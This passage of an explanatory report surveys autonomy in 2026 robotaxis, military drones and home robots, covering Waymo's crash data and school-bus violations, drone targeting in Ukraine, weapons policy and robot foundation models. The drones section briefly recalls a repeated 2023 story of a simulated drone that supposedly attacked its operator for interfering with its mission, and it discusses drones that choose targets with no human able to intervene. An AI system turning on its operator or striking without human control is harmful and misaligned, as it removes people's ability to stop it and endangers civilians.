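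Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, which ordinary buyers can get, are Level 2. Level 3 cars are very rare. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

The "certain conditions" are the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive. The domain can grow or shrink without any change in level. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo was adding almost 250 square miles across five areas within a week. The company has also stopped using freeways twice in 2026, first for more than two months until the end of July and again in November, but it remained a Level 4 operator throughout.

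A Level 4 car can therefore be both highly autonomous and very limited, because the levels measure how far people have withdrawn from the driving, but not how general the car's abilities are. A shuttle that drives itself round one airport loop qualifies as Level 4, although it can do far less than a careful human driver. A Level 5 car would be able to drive in more places, but it still could not cook, write software or decide that its passenger should go somewhere else.

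### How many robotaxis are on the road?

Waymo had at least 3,800 robotaxis at the start of September 2026, according to city-by-city Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). More than 1,200 were in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Newer markets such as Denver and Tampa had only dozens each.

Official data from California support InsideEVs' figure of over 500,000 paid trips a week for Waymo as a whole. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. That would be roughly 70% of the company's rides, which is plausible because its two largest fleets are there. The September total also works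 out at no more than about 24 rides per car per day.

Herger's estimate of about 4 million rides a month looks too high. He scaled it from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone. That figure would leave almost none of California's September total for the 900 cars in Los Angeles. At 500,000 rides a week, the monthly total would be about 2.2 million.

The number of rides also doesn't show how far the cars drive. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas, but there isn't enough data to tell which. An empty robotaxi still has to sense, predict and brake, so miles measure the amount of autonomous driving better than rides do, although rides are a better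 measure of its usefulness.

Other companies have also launched robotaxi services in the United States and China. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began offering public rides in Las Vegas that September, in a vehicle without a steering wheel. In China, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis, as does Baidu's Apollo Go, which reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025. That figure is a year older than Waymo's, so it gives a sense of scale but not a ranking.

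### Do robotaxis crash less than people?

The available evidence indicates that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, although much of the peer-reviewed research comes from Waymo itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers took data on Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and compared it with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places.

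Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 groups of crash types showed a significant increase.

Independent researchers then found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS report, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For instance, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but generally not if somebody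 complained of pain and then left.

Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly one every 780,000 miles. Human drivers in the same areas had roughly one every 250,000 miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its cars were also 91% less likely per mile to rear-end another vehicle. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though there was little data.

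Judging each crash by hand leaves room for error. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would fall from 68% to about 60%. But people underreport crashes, so the human total omits many that the researchers would have counted for Waymo, which understates Waymo's advantage. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result.

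Insurance claims data don't depend on what drivers report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with human-driven recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains very little of the gap.

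The injury figures need more caution because an empty car has fewer people in it to hurt, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Overall, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when a passenger was aboard. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Leaving the car empty benefits the people who would otherwise have been in it, but it doesn't show better driving.

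Deaths are too rare to measure in studies of this size. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even average human drivers might have had none over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that Waymo's newer figures cover more than 220 million miles, and that the company claims 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. Waymo claims to have avoided 45 such crashes, which implies that it had about three where human drivers would have had 48. These results are encouraging, but the company calculated them itself.

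These results do not apply to other companies. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other operators in its data because, unlike Waymo, they do not voluntarily publish their driverless mileage. The results also compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including drunk and sleepy ones. That is the right standard for public safety, but it is lower than a comparison with alert, sober drivers.

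### The school-bus failures

Crash rates also don't count dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

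The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry in October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo told the agency that a software fix had reached every affected car by 17 November, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles. Unlike most car owners, a robotaxi company can repair its whole fleet by changing the software, but a mistake in that software also affects every car.

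The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The violations continued, reaching at least two dozen in the city by January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own investigation.

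On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which describes the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that nobody was hurt. Better driving software might have made the question unnecessary, but here the car should have kept waiting instead of following the assistant's advice.

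The NTSB was also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, where a child ran into the road from between stopped cars. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. This crash alone does not suggest the same kind of defect, since the child appeared suddenly and the car did brake.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the school-bus fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

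NHTSA's finding proves that the fix did not stop every violation, but it may still have made them less frequent. The period after the fix was much longer than the part of the school year before it, and Waymo's fleet was growing, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if each car had become less likely to commit a violation. To determine whether the fix helped, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. The lack of a comparable rate also weakens Waymo's defence. Its safety chief pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, but they also drive far more miles there than Waymo's few hundred cars.

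These failures were malfunctions. The district asked Waymo to take the cars off the road during school hours, and Waymo could still have done so but chose not to. The dispute was therefore between people about how to use the cars.

### A narrow agent

A robotaxi that can request advice from a remote assistant is still a narrow agent, because it does so only occasionally and still controls its own movements.

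The car in the invented example satisfies Kenton and colleagues' causal test only within a small range. It brakes because of what it predicts will happen, and it would pass the van if the prediction changed. But if the streets changed in a way that its model did not represent, it could not work out a new way of driving by itself. Waymo's engineers would have to notice the problem and retrain it, so part of the ability to adapt belongs to the company, as with the robot vacuum cleaner.

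The forecast was right that self-driving cars would become agents. In the forecast, this was a step towards machines with wide-ranging goals of their own, but Waymo reached hundreds of thousands of rides a week with cars that plan only how to finish the current trip safely.

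## How much do drones decide for themselves?

Unlike a robotaxi, which makes all the driving decisions on its trip, most military drones share decisions with a person, and the division can change several times in one flight. The best evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In most of the drones known to be in use there, software does some of the flying but a person still chooses what to attack, though Russia's V2U drone may be an exception.

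### Who decides at each stage?

A drone strike involves decisions about how to reach the area, where to look, what an object is, whether to attack it and how to steer the last stretch. The table shows who or what makes each decision for three drones. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. The Lyutyi is a Ukrainian drone that can attack oil refineries more than 1,000 km away. The entries for these two come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Those for the third drone, the V2U, come from Bondar (2026), *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

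| Stage | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Lyutyi | V2U, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot | Software flies parts of a route that people planned | Software |
| Search | Pilot, often with help from a reconnaissance drone | People, before launch | Software |
| Identification | Pilot, sometimes after software highlights an object | People, before launch | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot or commander | People, before launch | Probably software |
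| Final approach | Software | Mainly a pilot | Software |

The two Ukrainian drones rely on software at different stages of flight. An FPV pilot flies to the target area and hands over to software at the end, while the Lyutyi flies much of its long route by itself and a person usually steers the final approach. People also plan the Lyutyi's flight in detail beforehand. One operator told CSIS that he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages. An FPV strike does not save much labour either, since it typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

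Terminal guidance is the software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has chosen. The pilot marks an object in the video, and the software tracks it and corrects the drone's course. The software doesn't have to identify the object. Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone, for example, follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, but according to Bondar it can't tell an armoured vehicle from anything else. Only the pilot judges whether the shape is a legitimate target.

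### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A jammer drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote assistants can pull over, but a drone that depends on a pilot's steering will probably crash or drift off course. Both armies jam heavily, so each has a strong reason to let software take over wherever the link is likely to fail. The link is often likely to fail close to the target, because many portable jammers cover only the few hundred metres around a valuable vehicle.

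Suppose a pilot marks a vehicle as the target from 1 km away and the drone flies at 90 km/h, so it arrives 40 seconds later. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the pilot has no contact for the final 12 seconds, and the drone would probably miss without terminal guidance. Terminal guidance means it can still hit the vehicle, but the pilot cannot call off the attack during those 12 seconds, even if a bus full of civilians pulls up alongside.

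Jamming therefore moves the last human decision earlier without removing it. The wider the jammed area, the earlier the operator has to decide and the less specific the decision is. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies a target by itself after losing contact. The operator has approved a place and a kind of target, but not the particular vehicle. If the link could fail at any point, the last human decision would be the launch.

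Other problems also make autonomy useful. Hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals, and a delay of two or three seconds in the link makes it hard for a pilot to hit a fast vehicle manually. Pilots also need less skill when software helps them. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot stay in control without a radio signal. The cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives, and Bondar argues that the Molniya's guidance software gives similar protection without those drawbacks. Gwern and Omohundro predicted that competition would remove people from decisions because people are slow, but in Ukraine the unreliable connection between pilots and drones has mattered at least as much.

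### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She reported that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

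These two claims are consistent. If each drone hits with probability p, a unit needs on average 1/p drones for one hit. That is about eight drones when p is 12%, and 1.3 when p is 75%.

However, the percentages come from interviewees who agreed they were correct, not from a measured trial, and some of the people CSIS interviewed make such systems. The gain also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that even highly skilled pilots hit only 30–50% of the time without guidance, so the software might double their success rate, while it might multiply an average pilot's by five. The term "hit" is also loose, since the drones land within what operators call a reasonable radius and may strike a tank without destroying it. Guidance probably helps a lot in heavy jamming, but exactly how much is uncertain.

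Few drones had such software at the time. In 2024, Ukraine built about 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, or about 0.5% of that total.

The study also found that AI handled separate tasks and that people still decided whether to attack. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarised the study as finding that no system handled the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it. CSIS wrote only that systems "typically" do not do so, but it also concluded that unmanned systems in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous, which leaves little room for exceptions.

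Reports from later in 2026 mostly support that conclusion for Ukraine's own drones. The capture of the Russian position required no infantry, but an earlier all-robot attack had relied on remote control, and The Decoder cautions that unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that both sides had deployed semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

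UNN's experts disagree about how far software already chooses targets. One says that drones use it to select and recognise targets on long-range strikes against Russian supply lines, and that a drone with stored images of tanks and other vehicles can carry out its task independently. Elsewhere, the article says that AI cannot yet decide which vehicle to hunt and can only fly towards whatever best matches a stored image. These may be two descriptions of the same behaviour. If three trucks are in view and the software flies the drone at the one that best matches its stored image, it has selected a target, even though it cannot judge which truck matters most.

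### Russia's V2U

The V2U is the strongest evidence that a drone in combat has handled the whole sequence. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system". Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 found modems that could have connected the drones to an operator. In those intercepted in October and November, they found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no modem or other means of outside communication.

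Because the drone had no modem, nobody could approve its target during the flight. That doesn't prove the drone chose the target itself, since a simple missile can fly to fixed coordinates without any link. The evidence for independent choice is therefore the recognition software and the drones' behavior. According to one report that Bondar cites, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together.

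That incident is the most detailed account of a V2U apparently choosing its own target, but it is less conclusive than it appears. It happened before the interceptions in which specialists still found modems, so an operator might have been able to redirect the drones. The aircraft without a link came later. Bondar's "likely" is a fair word for such evidence, which comes largely from one side in the war.

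*Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande two months later, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements may use different standards. By the paper's stricter standard, an autonomous drone receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. A drone that flies to an area and attacks whatever resembles a vehicle would not meet that standard, even though it would choose whom to kill.

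Software of this kind can be dangerous even if it is simple. According to Bondar, the V2U recognises vehicles, buildings and human activity by contrast, shape and movement, without a fuller understanding of what they are, and Russia has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The V2U is a narrow agent that identifies targets very crudely. It is very different from the simulated drone in a widely repeated 2023 story, which supposedly attacked its operator for interfering with its mission.

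The V2U is also not typical of Russian drones. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancet. A Molniya operator picks the target before the software takes over. The Lancet's maker advertises advanced AI, but Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one celebrated strike thought the drone moved as if a person were steering it.

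### Have drones formed swarms?

A group of drones flying at once is a true swarm only if the drones coordinate with one another and adjust their plans together. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, the functions for which a swarm depends on AI include working with other drones, targeting and dividing up tasks. If one drone fails, another should take over its task without an order from a person.

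A 2025 CSIS study found only small-scale experiments with drone swarms in Ukraine. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including a plan for one large aircraft to direct ten small ones, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used them in combat. Russia readily sends unfinished weapons to the front, so she takes the lack of sightings as a sign that the idea never got beyond the concept stage.

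The V2U again comes closest. Groups of six or seven fly in formation, and if air defences destroy one, the others reportedly take evasive action and regroup. Their wings carry distinctive painted markings, and Bondar infers that these may let each drone's camera recognise the others without radio. Simple rules, such as keeping the neighbouring drone in view and turning away when it disappears, could produce much of this behaviour, as they do in flocks of birds. That would still be a form of coordination, but the drones wouldn't need to agree on a plan.

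### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. A system with a person in the loop cannot attack until that person approves. If the person is on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can intervene. If the person is out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses the first two arrangements and that a human should make the final decision.

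The terms describe stages of a flight better than whole drones. An FPV pilot is in the loop when marking a target. During the approach, the pilot is on the loop and can still make small corrections. Once jamming cuts the connection, the pilot is out of the loop, although the target is still the one the pilot chose. An army can therefore truthfully claim that a person approved every strike, even if no one could have stopped some of them after the connection was lost.

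A person on the loop also needs enough time to notice a mistake. If one person watches 20 drones and spends ten seconds checking each, a full round takes more than three minutes. The drone in the example above would have hit its target long before its next check.

Civilian delivery drones suit this kind of supervision better, because nobody is trying to jam them and they can usually abandon a delivery safely. Each drone flies a planned route by itself while a person at a control centre monitors it and can send it home or make it land. The ordinary US rules for small commercial drones require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight and fly only one at a time, which would make parcel delivery far too expensive. Companies such as Wing and Zipline therefore operate as certified air carriers, with exemptions from the Federal Aviation Administration that let one person supervise several drones.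 The permitted number depends on the company's approval. In August 2025 the agency proposed general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, so that companies would rely less on individual exemptions.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The United States does not require a person in the loop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. An FPV drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot has marked does not meet this definition, but the V2U would if Bondar is right.

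The directive permits such weapons under certain conditions. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the version in force since January 2023 requires weapons to function as intended, operate within a limited area and allow for termination. They must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that does not specify how much judgment is required. A drone with no radio link could meet the termination condition only through limits people set before launch, such as a time after which it stops searching.

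President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also places responsibility for AI within that chain instead of with outside regulators. Gallego feared that a hurried revision could cut testing short or weaken human judgment over the use of force. His concern about testing is well founded, because a drone that follows every order can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

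Bondar and Mande want the new definition to cover more than drones. Armies increasingly use software that combines information from many sensors and assigns targets to many weapons. If this software picks the targets, each drone may be a simple tool while the choice takes place on a server. They propose including any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not it is inside the weapon. This would close a gap in the definition, but it does not settle the case in which an officer approves a long list of targets so quickly that the approval means little.

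### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their seventh review conference. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that they gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The members did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, and the experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028.

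António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

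Supporters of binding rules point out that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Those judgments depend on the circumstances of each attack, so they are hard to make before anyone knows what the target is. The UN human rights office also questions who would answer for a wrongful attack, and warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that hunt people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, but only restrict the rest, Anews reported.

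Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, whoever or whatever selects the target, so new obligations are unnecessary. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. Bondar and Mande also argue to the Pentagon that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, so an army that waits falls behind.

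The evidence from Ukraine only partly supports the claim about accuracy. Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to hit the target its pilot chose, and fewer misses may well mean fewer accidental deaths. But the evidence doesn't show that software chooses targets well, and the reports about the V2U suggest that it can choose very badly. That supports separate rules for guiding a drone to a target and for choosing the target, much as the Red Cross proposes. The argument that existing law is enough has a different weakness, which is that the law states what an attacker must do but not how much a commander must know about a weapon's likely target before launching it.

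A binding treaty would also be hard to enforce. Public information often doesn't establish how much a person was involved in a particular attack, and two drones that look identical may run different software. Inspectors could count missiles, but to learn whether a person or the software had picked a target, they would need access to the code and mission records. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots sees the UN General Assembly as an alternative if the convention's members remain deadlocked in 2028. A majority vote there would be enough to start negotiations, but it could not make the United States or Russia join the resulting treaty.

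## What can home robots do without human help?

The home robots already in wide use each do a single job. The market for robots that clean floors or mow lawns is worth about $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. A robot vacuum cleaner can work alone because its small mistakes are easy to fix. If it drifts 10 cm off its path, it can clean the missed strip later. But a robot that reaches for a glass and misses by 10 cm may knock it off the table.

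Most housework involves handling objects, which is why home robots are so far behind robotaxis and drones. Epoch AI's 2026 assessment of autonomous robots found that companies already use them to deliver food, inspect underwater pipes and move goods around warehouses. Robots that pick up varied objects are reliable mainly in warehouses, where people can arrange the building to suit them, which isn't possible in every home.

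### From a camera image to a movement

Engineers can't write a rule for every way a towel might lie on a floor, so companies automating housework use robot foundation models. Developers train these large models on broad data, such as images, text and robot movements, and then adapt them to control robots. A common design, the vision-language-action model, builds on a vision-language model, like the one Waymo uses for rare scenes, but outputs movements as well as words.

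Suppose an owner asks a robot to put a shirt in the laundry basket. The model takes in the request, the latest camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Some models first generate a smaller task, such as "pick up the shirt". If the robot has two arms with seven joints each and needs 50 commands a second, one second of movement is 50 × 14 = 700 numbers, each the position of one joint at one moment. The robot makes the movements, takes new images and repeats the process. If the shirt slips out of its grip, the new images show the shirt on the floor, and the next sequence starts by reaching down.

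A large model is too slow to calculate every command separately, but a long sequence of commands planned in advance would soon be out of date. Figure's *Helix* describes one solution, in which a slower network interprets the scene and the request, and a faster one uses the result to update the robot's movements 200 times a second.

### Learning from people and from practice

Most of these models learn first by imitation. A person does the chore while software records images and movements, and training adjusts the model until it outputs similar movements when given similar images. Often the person steers the robot, so the recorded movements suit its body exactly, but this takes a lot of work. Epoch AI reports that a Google DeepMind robot learned to lace shoes from 2,000 demonstrations and succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task. On a messier version, with 3,000 demonstrations,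 it succeeded 40% of the time.

Developers can collect demonstrations faster if they don't need a robot present. *RDT2*, which describes a robot model for household skills, reports more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations recorded with a hand-held device. Figure collects videos of people through an app, and its *Introducing Index* claims that the resulting dataset has more than 16 million videos. Videos of people are plentiful, but a human hand differs from a robot's, so the model also has to learn how to get the same result with a different body.

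Demonstrations mostly show chores going well, so a small error can put a robot trained by imitation in a position where it has no example to copy. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, helps because the robot also learns from its own attempts. ByteDance's GR-RL, which adds reinforcement learning to demonstrations, threads a lace through a shoe's eyelets 83% of the time, though it takes about five times as long as a person.

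Practice in the real world is slow and breaks things, so companies train robots in simulation as much as they can. 1X (2026) says it trains NEO in many simulations running in parallel. Simulation works better for walking and balance than for laundry, because software can model a rigid body much more accurately than a crumpled sheet.

### How the main designs differ

The American robotics company Physical Intelligence built its π0.5 model on a vision-language model and trained it on web images as well as robot movements. The company's paper *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting, rather than agility. After training on data from about 104 homes, the model performed almost as well in unfamiliar homes as a model trained in those same homes.

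Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 is also built on a vision-language model. It has plugged and unplugged power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer, and it kept working when researchers physically disturbed the robot.

Figure has put more emphasis on the whole body. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that controls walking, balance and hands together, using cameras, touch and the robot's sense of its own position. Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, but its successor, Helix 2.5, learned entirely from Index before Figure trained it on particular chores.

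1X uses a video-generating model to predict what doing a chore would look like. Software then works out which movements would make the prediction come true.

All these companies are betting that broad training works better than training from scratch on each chore. The best evidence for this in Epoch AI's assessment comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which compared a broadly trained model with single-task models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task, but it still needed extra training for each one, as the other companies' models do for difficult chores.

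A robot trained by imitation normally makes movements like those people made in similar situations, rather than comparing the expected results of several actions as the robotaxi in the invented example did. The tidy room it seems to aim for is therefore largely the goal of the people who demonstrated the chore and trained the model.

### Epoch AI's ratings of household chores

Epoch AI reviewed published demonstrations and commercial use, and put each task into one of five categories:

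- **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of what the task requires, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or in a limited role.
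- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value.

None of the six household tasks reached the pilot category.

| Task | Rating | What robots have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Cooked meat, an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich | A complete pasta dish or salad, and learning new recipes |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Picked up a can and poured, with spills | Unfamiliar plants and rooms |
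| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped surfaces, washed a pan | One robot that does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, using a lift | Taking the bag out of its bin and closing it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home | Commercial use with the full range of clothes |
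| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Made beds and put clothes in baskets in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first attempt |

Epoch AI concluded that the main obstacle for home robots is handling new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Robots also take two to ten times as long as people to do housework, but that matters less because the owner can go out while the robot works.

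Folding shows why transfer matters so much, because a household has many kinds of laundry and buys new items. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard, but those towels were simple and uniform. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans.

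Epoch AI ran no tests of its own, so its ratings depend heavily on what companies chose to publish. It partly corrects for this by assuming that a robot can't transfer a skill unless someone has explicitly shown that it can.

### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure tested transfer directly in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026), and had robots running Helix 2.5 do three chores there. The table gives the rules, from Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), and the results, from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*.

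| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 40% |
| Fold towels | The four corners of each towel within an inch of one another | 3 minutes per towel | 62% |
| Make a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |

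The overall success rate of 56% comes from 420 trials. The three percentages are consistent with 140 trials of each chore, with 56, 87 and 94 successes. Figure counted a trial as a failure if the chore was only partly finished or if a person had to step in for safety. For each chore, it used the same version of the model in every home, and it kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the tests out of the chore training.

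Figure also trained an otherwise identical version that never learned from Index, and it succeeded in 9% of trials. This comparison is the strongest part of the test, because easy homes or generous rules would have helped both versions and can't readily explain a sixfold difference. But the weaker version had no earlier training to build on, and Figure did not report the same comparison with a version that started from a vision-language model. The result is therefore good evidence that broad training helps, but much weaker evidence that human videos are the best kind of broad training.

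Figure calls the result "zero-shot", which here means that the homes and objects were new to the robots, though the chores were not. As Salvador explains, the robots had already trained on each chore elsewhere, and Figure made a separate version of the model for each one. Index also contains some examples of the chores. Figure says that no single test chore makes up more than 1.9% of Index, but if that is a share of 16 million videos, there could still be about 300,000 videos of one chore.

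Nobody outside Figure appears to have repeated the test, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. Figure chose the homes, the chores and the time limits, and the rented homes probably had no children or pets in the way. Some competitors claim that the robot can't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too strong if Figure's numbers are right, since memorisation can't easily explain 237 successes with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. But three familiar chores are a narrow basis for calling a robot general-purpose, and Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

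The company also reported that more data improves the model predictably. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, the largest on eight times as much data as the smallest. It then used the smaller models to predict how well the largest would match movements in recordings held back from training, and was off by only 0.54% of the total improvement. This is encouraging, but a model that predicts recorded movements better won't necessarily complete more household tasks.

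### Why long chores go wrong

Robots find long chores hard because small risks of failure add up. If a chore has n steps, the robot completes each with probability p, and a single failure ruins the chore, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ.

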